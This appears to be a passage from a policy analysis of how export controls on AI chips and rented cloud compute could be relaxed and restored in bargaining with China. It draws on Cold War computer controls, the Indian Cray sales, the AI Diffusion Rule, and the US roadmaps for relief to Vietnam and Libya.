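A 90-day wind-down period leaves enough time for a serious training run, though not for one at the frontier. A target that knows the deadline has good reason to postpone other work, put all its rented chips on its most important run and download the result on the last day. Publishing the wind-down period helps ordinary customers adjust, but it helps a target that has broken the agreement just as much.

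The lag matters for small clusters too. A data centre just under the November rule's limit, with about 758 H100s, could perform 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at the same utilisation. That is about 70% of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, and such a data centre has no deadline to meet.

Both formulas apply to chips sold outright. Two years after sales stopped, the 414,000 chips still working in the earlier example could do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, four times as many as the 100,000 rented chips can do during the lag. They could do nearly as many in the next 90 days.

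### Where China's computing power comes from

How much a sender can withdraw also depends on how much of the target's compute falls into each of these categories. The most detailed recent estimates for China come from an October 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), published before the United States restricted rentals. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary, gives a total equivalent to 4.6 million H100s in 2026 and 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Computing power rented abroad would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million over the same period, reaching 32% of the total, which press accounts of the forecast describe as "nearly a third".

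IFP estimated that rented chips would supply about 24% and smuggled chips 22% in late 2026, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026), a Korean report that draws on The Wall Street Journal. The Straits Times puts the smuggled share at 7% for the end of 2027. The two smuggling figures are hard to reconcile, because 22% of 4.6 million is about a million H100-equivalents, while 7% of 8.8 million is about 620,000, and chip failures would not account for that large a drop in a year. Perhaps the 7% counts only chips that arrive during 2027. The figure of a million is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000 of those.

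The rented share is the least certain. A post from May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is almost twice IFP's figure for all of China's compute. Cloud companies may know how much they rent to Chinese customers, but they don't publish it. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was still mapping these rentals in August 2026, after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to them.

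Estimates of the total vary less, though still a good deal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up the work that Chinese AI companies need to do. A colleague had got 2.7 million by counting chips and cloud access. The first figure involved a lot of guessing, as its author admits, so the close match may be partly luck.

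A country imposing restrictions cannot withdraw the computing power that China's own factories supply, though those factories are still far behind. In testimony in June 2026, Feith cited IFP's estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, compared with 6.89 million for US production. ServerNews reports that a shortage of fast memory is the main obstacle to making more, although Huawei has brought forward its next training chip by nine months, to early 2027.

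If IFP's forecast is roughly right, cutting off rentals at the end of 2027 would remove up to a third of China's advanced compute. The rest would already be in China, in chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled or made at home. That is a substantial threat but far from a total cut-off, and the threat weakens as domestic production grows. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a scenario in which the United States ends unlicensed rentals, smuggling and H200 licences all at once. The ratio of US to Chinese compute then doubles in 2027, from 6 to 12. By 2030 it is either 17 or 5, depending mostly on how fast China expands its own chip production.

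### Whether renting is safer than selling

Suppose a government offers 100,000 H200-class chips for a year, and then the agreement breaks down. If it rented them out, the target can use them for 365 days plus a 90-day lag, enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations at 40% utilisation. If it sold them, the target can use them for as long as they remain competitive for frontier training, which the Institute for Progress and Epoch AI both put at roughly four years. With 9% of the chips failing each year, that is enough for about 4.2 × 10²⁷ operations.

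On these assumptions, selling gives the target about 2.7 times as much computation as renting. Renting therefore has an advantage for the sender, but a smaller one than the ease of closing an account might suggest. The advantage is greatest when relief is short, and the ratio is almost seven if the agreement lasts only three months. It disappears if the sender rents out 2.7 times as many chips as it would have sold, or chips that are 2.7 times as fast. This is a practical concern because the January 2026 policy allows sales only up to the H200, while cloud customers could rent the newer Blackwell chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that in May 2026 there was no cap on how many they could rent.

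Access to rented computing power can end quickly. Within ten days of the November rule, the Chinese company Z.AI was having trouble with a model it had meant to release that month. Moonshot AI expected a cut-off to lengthen the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. Both reports come from Reuters, as cited by 정. Nvidia had also told its partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, so some of the restriction took effect well before the legal deadline.

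The rule cannot take back models that Chinese firms have already finished. A cut-off can delay the successor to Kimi K3, but Moonshot keeps K3. Chinese companies also don't need their own chips to put a finished model to use. Data centres full of US chips already serve Chinese models to customers around the world (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). If others are free to copy a model, American cloud companies can keep offering it after its developer has lost access to their services.

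The loss of computing power may also matter less at the frontier than the gap in compute suggests. According to figures given by ServerNews, IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for AI training as China, yet Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. IFP attributes much of this to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind after the new curbs and a crackdown on distillation. If both figures measure the same gap, the curbs and the crackdown together would add two or three months to it.

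Rental protects a sender well against the target slowly accumulating hardware, but poorly against what the target does with the hardware during the rental. It therefore suits a sender worried about losing its lead over several years, but does little for one worried about a single dangerous model, because the target may finish that model before anyone detects a breach. Limiting the total number of operations a customer can run in a given period would help more than limiting the number of chips. It would cap the amount of computation directly, and cloud companies have the usage records to apply it.

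Access is also easier to withdraw when the provider is American, because Washington can command an American cloud company more easily than a data-centre owner in Malaysia. In another of Rhodium Group's scenarios, the United States sends all Chinese rentals through large American cloud companies. This would make the compute about as easy to withdraw as possible, but Chinese customers would be renting more of it. The US lead falls from a peak of 7 to 1 in 2027 to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030, again depending on China's own production.

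Target governments can see these differences too, and they prefer the opposite order. Tang and Tran point out that owned chips can be cheaper than rented ones and are less exposed to policy changes. Wider sales of H200s could therefore reduce demand for rentals, while tighter limits on rentals could push firms to buy or smuggle chips. A sender that wants the target to rely on rented compute has to both restrict chip sales and offer acceptable rental terms.

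The supply of computing power can also be slow to return after a restriction is relaxed. 정 reports that the Emirati company DAMAC, which had reportedly supplied computing power to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the November rule took effect. If Washington relaxed the rule next spring, Chinese customers would regain legal access at once, but they could not rent from data centres that had not been built.

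## Performance thresholds and country groups, from the Cold War to 2026

Export rules for computing power usually have two settings that officials can change without rewriting the rest of the rule. The performance threshold is the speed above which an exporter needs a licence. The country group determines which threshold and review policy apply to a destination. When relations improve, the exporting country can raise the threshold for a whole group or move one country to a more favoured group, and it can reverse either step later. A higher threshold benefits every country in the group, including those that have done nothing to earn it. Moving a single country targets the reward more precisely, but demoting that country later is also a more direct insult.

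### CoCom and the two lists

The United States and its allies coordinated their Cold War controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which lasted from 1949 to 1994. Members kept common lists of restricted goods, and any member could block another's request to sell a listed item to a communist country.

During the Korean War, CoCom adopted stricter controls for China than for the Soviet Union, a gap officials called the "China differential". Members could ask for exceptions, and those for embargoed goods going to China rose from $3 million in 1954 to over $79 million in 1956, according to Kalijarvi's *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*. Britain then dropped the differential. Hansard (1957) records a minister's promise on 3 June to license for China anything Britain did not restrict for the Soviet bloc. Washington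 had agreed to ease the allied list but meant to keep its own embargo on all trade with China, as The Press reported in *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban* (1957). That embargo lasted until 1971, by which time it mostly kept American firms out of a market that British, French and Japanese competitors were supplying.

CoCom brought in a new China differential in 1969, covering 42 items, and dismantled it as relations thawed. By March 1975 computers were the only item left, as Gong found in *Computers for China* (2025), a history based on archives in five countries. Relief for computers came one machine at a time, and slowly. In May 1975 the French subsidiary of Control Data, a US company, applied to sell China a Cyber 172 for processing data from offshore oil exploration. China would not accept on-site inspections. The parties settled on a company technician who would stay for eighteen months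 without unrestricted access to the machine. Washington approved the sale in October 1976, a month after Mao's death, and officials described it as a gesture of support for the new leadership. The computer arrived in September 1979. (Earlier that year, President Carter had suggested long-term leases as a way round the controls, and Deng Xiaoping found the idea acceptable.)

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 led to tighter export controls on the Soviet Union and looser ones on China. The United States cut off advanced technology exports to the Soviet Union, and CoCom largely stopped granting exceptions for sales there. In March 1980, the United States proposed more favourable treatment for China, and by mid-April the other CoCom members had essentially agreed. From late 1985, CoCom let its members approve many sales to China without referring each one to the committee. After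 the killings in Beijing in June 1989, the United States halted further easing. This mostly blocked new concessions and left earlier ones in place, which is much easier than taking back goods or permissions.

In June 1990, after the fall of communist governments across Eastern Europe, CoCom shortened its industrial list and offered easier terms to Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. A British file from the early 1990s, summarised on Nonpro Archive's *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023), describes Britain's plan for reforming states in general, which was to start with modest procedural relaxations and go further as each country put effective export controls in place and made progress on democracy and arms control. Finally, CoCom could take the country off the list of restricted destinations. The US position was similar or a little more cautious, and Washington opposed inviting China or Vietnam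 because neither was undergoing major reform.

### Four tiers and a rising threshold

In the 1990s the United States measured computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. In January 1996 it sorted the world into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
| 2 | Latin America, South Africa, much of South-East Asia | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
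| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related users, above 7,000 for civilians |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Syria, Sudan | Always, and officials almost always refused |

*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists six criteria for assigning a country to a tier: weapons programmes of concern, membership of non-proliferation agreements, the quality of the country's own export controls, UN sanctions, its licensing history and its overall relations with the United States. A government could improve its standing on most of these by its own conduct. That made the tiers better suited to bargaining than today's general chip controls, which contain no condition a target government can meet.

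In practice the thresholds moved far more than the countries did. For civilian buyers in tier 3, the level above which a sale needed a licence rose as follows:

| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 27-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every fifteen months. From August 2000 the same limit applied to military buyers in tier 3. The limits rose because of technology rather than diplomacy. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) connects the last rise to Intel's Itanium chip, since a popular server with 32 of them would have reached 190,000 MTOPS. In another of its *Export Controls* reports, GAO criticized the evidence because officials had relied on manufacturers'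 statements about their next mass-produced processors rather than on actual sales. A sender that raises its limits this way has little to bargain with, because the target can expect the next increase whatever it does.

Congress reversed part of the relaxation in November 1997, which the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* called the first such roll-back in recent history. The 1996 rules had left exporters to judge whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian, and several machines had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty over 17 of the computers sent to Russia and paid an $8.5 million fine. Under the new law, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3. If any reviewing agency objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence.

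The law also slowed future relaxations. The president could raise the notification level only six months after justifying the change to Congress, and had to give 120 days' notice before removing a country from tier 3 (60 days from October 2000). A country negotiating for relief would have had to wait months for it, even with the president's support.

Notification gave officials a quick way to respond to events. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports 938 proposed sales in just over a year. Agencies let 828 proceed and required licences for 101, of which they eventually approved 16. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the United States imposed sanctions, which agencies cited as grounds for objecting to computer sales. They required licences for 21 of the 39 sales to India proposed over the whole period. India stayed in tier 3 throughout, so the United States tightened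 controls on it without changing its group or the threshold.

### Supercomputers under guard

The United States sometimes relaxed restrictions on the most powerful computers only if the buyer accepted safeguards at its site. In the best-known case, India asked for a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. US officials worried that it would help India design nuclear weapons, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. By December 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections, which India saw as infringing its sovereignty, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. In October 1987 India accepted a single-processor model, the XMP-14, instead of the dual-processor XMP-24 it had wanted, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S.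 Computer*.

The weather centre put the machine into service in March 1989. According to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* (1996), it stayed under direct US security until 1994, and the terms ruled out space and nuclear research. The restrictions seem to have had some effect. A 1993 article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in Cray History's *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), cites Indian press reports that the centre had turned away engineers who wanted to run calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles.

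A second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, never left the factory. India gave up on the purchase in December 1992 after a two-year dispute in Washington over safeguards. By then it had spent $10 million, the price of the Cray, on developing its own supercomputer, the Param. The machine linked up to 256 small, easily available computers. Auerbach's article describes the latest Param as 28 times more powerful than the Cray India had agreed to buy. The US Energy Department later gave the series a more modest rating of about 2,000 MTOPS, though India did not let department officials test one. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against proliferation, still thought the policy was vindicated because it had made India do the work itself. This is a fair point if the aim was delay, but the policy left Washington with no say over whether India used the Param for weapons work or sold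 it abroad.

Checks after delivery were even weaker. The 1997 law required officials to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to tier 3. GAO found that they completed 104 of 390 visits in the first year, including one of 191 in China. China refused all such visits until June 1998, so 105 of the machines there could not be checked. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate required for a visit, because US rules did not yet oblige exporters to obtain one. Even a completed visit confirmed only a computer's location. Officials at the US nuclear laboratories told GAO that users could easily conceal what a machine was calculating.

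Raising a threshold could also remove a safeguard by accident. US officials had voted against selling a Cray computer to a secret Israeli military site because Americans could not visit the site. After the 1996 changes, the machine no longer counted as a supercomputer, so the sale could proceed without a security plan, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

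By 2000 the threshold had stopped working because builders had linked uncontrolled machines into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for tier 3. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the system ineffective. The November 2026 rule on rented compute avoids part of this problem by counting the total performance across a data centre, or several linked ones, instead of the speed of each machine.

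### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration returned to country groups in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sets out its three groups. A small circle of close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained barred. Everyone else fell into a large middle group, with several limits:

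- A company could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.
- Each country could receive up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington.
- Large cloud companies with trusted status could exceed the country caps, but could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country and 25% in the whole group.

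The doubled cap was useful relief because both sides could see what an agreement was worth. But the rule set out no way for a country to move from the middle group, which included Israel, Poland and Switzerland, to the favoured one. A Carnegie paper proposed saying openly that promotion was possible while leaving the exact conditions vague, to keep bargaining power. That vagueness may help to start a negotiation, but a promoted government needs to know exactly what would make it lose that status, or it will be reluctant to build anything that depends on it.

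No country ever tested the system, because BIS gave up enforcing the rule in May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster, when BIS rescinded most of the text in November 2026, it kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. In the meantime, Washington could hardly offer a doubled cap under a rule it had promised not to enforce, so it made individual deals. In November 2025, for example, it let a Saudi company and an Emirati company buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

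BIS also drafted a replacement that sorted buyers by the size of their order. According to press accounts described by Fudan University, orders below 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had the lightest treatment, and larger ones would have needed prior approval. For orders above 200,000, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. The administration withdrew the draft in March 2026. The November rule went back to naming countries and added five where BIS saw a risk of diversion.

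### Frozen and moving thresholds

A government that sets a threshold also has to decide what happens to it as chips improve. It can freeze the number, or tie it to the best chip on the market. If F(t) is the performance of the best chip in year t, the two limits are

frozen: L(t) = L(0)

moving: L(t) = k × F(t)

where k is the share of frontier performance that the target may buy. Suppose the best chip has a TPP of 40,000 today, that this figure grows by half each year, and that the sender starts with a limit of 20,000 in both cases, so that k is 0.5.

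| Year | Best chip | Frozen limit | Share of best | Moving limit | Share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 20,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 33% | 30,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 90,000 | 20,000 | 22% | 45,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 135,000 | 20,000 | 15% | 67,500 | 50% |

The frozen limit becomes stricter every year even if no one decides to tighten it. Under the moving limit, the target stays about twenty months behind. If the target buys 100,000 chips at the limit in each of years 0, 1 and 2, it accumulates 6 billion TPP under the frozen limit and 9.5 billion under the moving one, about 58% more.

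A moving limit suits a sender that mainly wants to keep its lead, but it is a poor way to deny a particular capability because it eventually rises past any fixed level. In the example, the target can legally buy a chip as good as today's best in less than two years. A frozen limit avoids this but eventually restricts ordinary computers. New desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. If the United States had kept its 1996 thresholds, exporters would have needed a licence to sell an ordinary office computer to a military buyer in China.

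American policy has moved back and forth between the two. In 2022 the Biden administration gave up the aim of staying a couple of chip generations ahead and froze its limits. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interprets the return of H20 sales in 2025 as a move back towards a "sliding scale", but one tied to Chinese chips, so that Nvidia may sell better chips as Huawei's improve. This gives Beijing a reason to support Huawei even while Chinese firms buy from Nvidia, since each domestic advance would push Washington to relax its controls further. A limit tied to the global frontier does not have this flaw, at least while Chinese chips remain behind that frontier.

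With a moving limit, the sender can also tighten restrictions mildly by no longer updating the limit. If relations worsen in year 1 of the example and the limit stays at 30,000, the target's share of frontier performance falls from 50% to 22% by year 3. The sender does not have to withdraw permission for any chip it has already allowed. Because the effect is slow, this could suit a gradual cooling of relations but not a serious breach.

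### Why other suppliers matter

A country can restore its own export controls in days, but it cannot restore other countries' controls. During the Cold War, a US refusal to sell gave foreign suppliers an opportunity, and some sales evaded the controls even though each CoCom member had a say over the others' sales. According to Gong, a French supplier used a Swiss subsidiary to sell China a missile-tracking instrument in 1972. In 1978, Chinese trade officials planned to put the United States behind countries that had diplomatic relations with China, and to exploit the conflict between Washington and American exporters.

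Supplier countries can also disagree about relaxing controls. The United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, had coordinated their sales to other countries since 1984. In 1993 the United States unilaterally raised the threshold in this agreement to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and raised its own threshold only to 1,500. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, gives members no veto over one another's exports. Members report certain refusals to one another within 60 days, but each decides for itself and may approve a sale that another has just refused.

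The same weakness affects today's controls on chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions in 2023, but these did not fully match the American ones. Rhodium Group noted that in mid-2025, Tokyo Electron and the Dutch firm ASML could still service machines that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC used for advanced chips. BIS was considering using the foreign direct product rule to force both countries to align with the American controls. The Carnegie Endowment warned that Japan and the Netherlands had many ways to delay cooperation if Washington treated them badly, and that in the worst case they might roll back their existing controls.

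If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all relaxed their equipment controls as part of an agreement with China, and the United States restored its own a year later, American toolmakers would immediately lose their Chinese customers. Tokyo Electron and ASML would still have Chinese orders to fill, and their governments might see no breach, or might not think it serious enough to justify the cost of restoring controls. China would keep buying lithography machines, the most important item, from ASML. The United States could try to block those sales through the foreign direct product rule, but it would then be in a dispute with its allies as well as with China. It would do better to agree with Japan and the Netherlands, before any relief begins, on what evidence would oblige all three to restore their controls, and how soon.

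## Relief in steps against agreed conditions: Vietnam and Libya

The general US controls on AI chips set no conditions that a target government can meet to gain relief, but some older restrictions did. In 1991 the United States told Vietnam what it would have to do at each of four stages and what it would get in return. In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and over the next two and a half years the United States ended nearly all its sanctions on Libya. Vietnam has since become a partner of the United States. Libya's leader died in 2011 after a Western air campaign, and North Korea cites his fate as a reason not to disarm.

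### The roadmap of April 1991

An earlier attempt at relief for Vietnam had failed over who should move first. In 1977 the Carter administration proposed opening diplomatic relations quickly and lifting trade controls afterwards. According to *The Vietnam-U.S. Normalization Process* (Manyin, 2005), a report for the US Congress, Hanoi would not accept relations or supply information on missing American soldiers until Washington pledged several billion dollars in reconstruction aid. Vietnam later softened its position, but Carter gave up the attempt after Vietnam allied itself with the Soviet Union and invaded Cambodia in 1978.

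On 9 April 1991 the United States gave Hanoi what it called a roadmap, meant to offer a "more systematic and concrete" path (quoted in *After Saigon's Fall*, 2021). Assistant Secretary of State Richard Solomon described the plan to Congress the next day. The table follows the Los Angeles Times' account of his testimony, *U.S. May Let Groups Travel, Do Business in Vietnam* (1991), and adds what Washington then did.

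| Phase | What had to happen | What Vietnam would receive | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vietnam and the Cambodian government it backed sign a peace accord | Visits by US business and veterans' groups; Vietnamese diplomats in New York may travel more than 25 miles | Eased both travel rules in 1991 |
| 2 | UN officials arrive in Cambodia and arrange a ceasefire | A start on lifting the trade embargo | Allowed telephone links, sales for basic needs and conditional contracts in 1992 |
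| 3 | Six more months pass, and all Vietnamese troops and advisers have left Cambodia | End of the embargo, less US opposition to international loans, diplomatic offices in both capitals | Stopped opposing loans in July 1993, ended the embargo in February 1994, opened an office in early 1995 |
| 4 | Cambodia holds elections and a new assembly opens | Full diplomatic and economic relations | Established diplomatic relations in July 1995; normal trade took longer |

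Vietnam also had to make progress in accounting for missing Americans at every phase. The fate of more than 2,500 was unknown when the prisoners came home in 1973. The roadmap also sought the release of people held in re-education camps, according to *A Review of the 1998 National Intelligence Estimate on POW/MIA Issues* (2000), by the inspectors general of the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency. One official described the plan to reporters as a series of rewards for cooperation (Stars and Stripes, 1991).

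Most of the Cambodian conditions were public events with a date, such as signing an accord or holding an election, so anyone could see whether they had been met. But the US government decided what counted as "progress" on missing soldiers, and most of the delay came from that judgement. The plan was supposed to take two years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), but more than four passed before the two countries had diplomatic relations. The UN mission in Cambodia started work in March 1992, so the embargo could have ended around September 1992 if Washington had been satisfied on everything else, but it lasted another seventeen months.

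In July 1993 President Clinton said that progress was "simply not sufficient" to change the embargo. He named four areas in which he expected more:

- the recovery and return of remains;
- the remaining "discrepancy" cases, meaning people last known to be alive who had not come home, along with reported sightings of living prisoners;
- joint investigations with Laos along the border;
- access to documents.

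This replaced one vague condition with four somewhat less vague ones. On the same day, Clinton said the United States would no longer oppose arrangements by France, Japan and others to resume international lending to Vietnam. This let him reward Vietnam for what it had done so far while still withholding what it wanted most.

The United States also took some very small steps. In December 1992 it allowed American firms to sign contracts that would take effect only if the embargo ended. Fitzwater (1992), the White House press secretary, announced that they could also open offices, hire staff and carry out feasibility studies. This showed Vietnam what further cooperation would bring, while delivering almost nothing that Washington would need to take back. It also gave American companies a stake in the next step, which they were already pressing for because they feared losing business to European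 and Japanese competitors.

### Rationed cooperation

Hanoi also moved in small steps. Between 1974 and 1992 it returned the remains of more than 300 Americans. Manyin writes that virtually all US analysts agree Vietnam had stored several hundred sets of remains and released them in increments when it was useful. No one outside Vietnam knew how many it had. A plan that rewards each act of cooperation gives the target a reason to ration its cooperation, especially if the sender doesn't know how much the target still holds.

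Veterans' groups disagreed about the pace. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the commander of the American Legion argued that the United States would lose all its leverage on the issue of missing Americans if it recognised Vietnam, though other groups gave the policy cautious approval. Jeffrey Bader of the State Department later defended the policy in testimony to Congress, saying that before each major step the president had reviewed the results so far and judged that the step was the best way to get more.

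The Legion's forecast looks too pessimistic. A 1998 intelligence estimate, written after the embargo had ended and the embassies had opened, concluded that Vietnam had become more helpful. Senator Robert Smith attacked it as shoddy and possibly politicised. The inspectors general reviewed the charges and found that the main judgement held up, but thought the estimate had overstated its case that Vietnam was no longer storing remains. A June 1999 Defense Department study had found strong evidence that Vietnamese officials took five sets of remains to Hanoi and never returned them. The National League of POW/MIA Families' *Vietnam's Ability to Account for Missing Americans* (2024) still maintains that Washington gave up important leverage without getting matching results, although it says Vietnam has been more responsive recently. A single case can't show whether slower relief would have produced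 more.

### The yearly waiver as a renewable test

After 1995, the main remaining economic restriction on Vietnam was the Jackson-Vanik amendment, part of the Trade Act of 1974. It denies normal tariff rates and government-backed credit to non-market economies that restrict emigration. The president can waive it for a year at a time if he finds that doing so would promote freer emigration. To renew the waiver, he has to recommend an extension to Congress about a month before it expires.

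If the president did not recommend an extension, the waiver lapsed and the restriction returned. If he did, relief continued unless both houses of Congress passed a resolution against it, and he could veto that resolution. In practice, opponents therefore needed two-thirds of each house to end a waiver he wanted to keep.

Clinton granted Vietnam its first waiver in March 1998. At first it mainly allowed two US agencies to finance and insure American business there. Opponents in Congress introduced resolutions of disapproval every year from 1998 to 2002 and lost each time; the Congressional Research Service (2001) reported the first few defeats. In the House, 163 members voted to end the waiver in 1998, 130 in 1999 and 91 in each of the next three years. Nobody introduced a resolution in 2003 or 2004.

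Meanwhile the waiver had become far more valuable to Vietnam. A trade agreement that took effect in December 2001 gave Vietnam normal tariff rates for as long as the waiver continued. US imports from Vietnam rose from $1.0 billion in 2001 to $5.2 billion in 2004, by which time the United States was Vietnam's largest trading partner. Vietnam now had the most to lose if the waiver was not renewed, but ending it would also have hurt American clothing importers, and Congress had largely stopped arguing about renewal. Relief that depends on regular renewal seems to work best in its first few years, when the country granting it is still willing to end it if the conditions are not met.

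The legal test also did not match the political dispute, since the statute covered emigration while much of the argument in Congress was about missing soldiers and human rights. Congress set a separate test for the missing in a 1996 law, which blocked money for any new diplomatic post in Vietnam, or for more staff at the existing mission, unless the president certified that Hanoi was "cooperating in full faith" in Clinton's four areas. The Justice Department advised that Congress could not constitutionally require this certification. Clinton still issued findings that Vietnam met this standard, as a courtesy to Congress, and repeated them in later years. These reviews made officials put a judgement in writing, even though the penalty for a negative one was small.

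Congress ended the yearly reviews in December 2006 by giving Vietnam permanent normal trade relations, shortly before it joined the World Trade Organization. This permanent status protects Vietnam only from the Jackson-Vanik restriction. In November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed extra tariffs of up to 35% on Vietnamese goods under a different section of the same Act. A decision is expected by 11 March 2027, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam urges US to objectively assess its trade-related efforts, achievements* (2026). A target that wants lasting relief has to check which other laws would let the sender impose a similar burden.

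### Vietnam's place in the chip rules

The US arms embargo on Vietnam, which dated from the 1960s, lasted much longer. President Obama eased it in October 2014 to allow sales for maritime security and lifted it in May 2016. BIS then removed Vietnam from Country Group D:5, its list of countries under a US arms embargo, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Amends EAR to Update Military Arms Embargo Status*.

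That change mattered for AI chips seven years later. Under the 2023 chip rule, officials presumed denial of licences mainly for destinations in D:5. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in a D:5 country, even if the companies operate elsewhere, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. Had Vietnam still been on that list, its companies would have faced the same rule as Chinese ones. Instead, exporters needed a licence to sell to Vietnam, but officials presumed approval. Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement covered some of its chips when sold to Vietnam, according to *US restricts China's access to some NVIDIA chips, Vietnam consequently impacted* (Tri Duc, 2023).

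Vietnam is in country groups D:1 (national security) and D:3 (chemical and biological weapons). The resulting licence requirements add delay and uncertainty, but the US-ASEAN Business Council (2026) probably overstates their effect when it argues that they prevent access to leading AI chips, since applications carry a presumption of approval. According to a Vietnamese government statement carried by The Peninsula (2026), President Trump told Vietnam's leader, Tô Lâm, in February 2026 that he would instruct agencies to remove the country from the restricted list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's country list, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, still had Vietnam in both groups in August. VietNamNet (2026) reported that a Vietnamese deputy prime minister was in Washington late that month asking for its removal. He met senior Commerce Department officials, according to Việt Nam News' *Deputy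 PM meets with senior US officials* (2026).

Under the 1991 roadmap, Hanoi knew what it had to do next. Trump's promise, as Hanoi reported it, had no conditions or date, so Vietnam can only keep asking him to fulfill it.

### Libya and the Lockerbie sanctions

The UN sanctions on Libya followed the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people in December 1988. Security Council Resolution 748 of 1992 banned flights to and from Libya and arms sales to it. Resolution 883 of 1993 froze some of its assets abroad and banned certain oil equipment. It also described how the sanctions could end in two stages. The Council was ready to suspend them once Libya had delivered two suspects for trial and satisfied French investigators looking into the bombing of another airliner. It would lift them when Libya had met the remaining demands, which included renouncing terrorism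 and paying compensation.

Libya refused to send the suspects to Britain or the United States. In 1998 the Council accepted a compromise under which a Scottish court would try them in the Netherlands. Resolution 1192 would suspend the sanctions as soon as the UN Secretary-General reported that the suspects had arrived. They landed on 5 April 1999, and the suspension took effect the same day without another vote. An automatic reward for a single visible act is about as credible a promise as a sender can make to a target that doubts its word.

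The Council had declared its resolve to restore the sanctions if Libya did not comply with the other demands. Some of those demands went unmet for more than four years, but the Council did not restore them. Restoring the sanctions would have taken a new decision by governments that had largely lost interest in them. In August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials and agreed to pay the families. On 12 September the Council lifted the sanctions in Resolution 1506, with the United States and France abstaining.

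### Payments released in parts

The compensation agreement was a contract between Libya and lawyers for the families. It was worth up to $10 million for each victim, or $2.7 billion in all. Libya paid the money into an escrow account, where a bank held it until certain events occurred. Each event was the end of one restriction:

| Event | Per victim | Total | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN lifts its sanctions | $4 million | $1.08 billion | The families received it after September 2003 |
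| US ends its trade sanctions | $4 million | $1.08 billion | The families received it after September 2004 |
| US removes Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism | $2 million | $540 million | The deadline passed and Libya took the money back |

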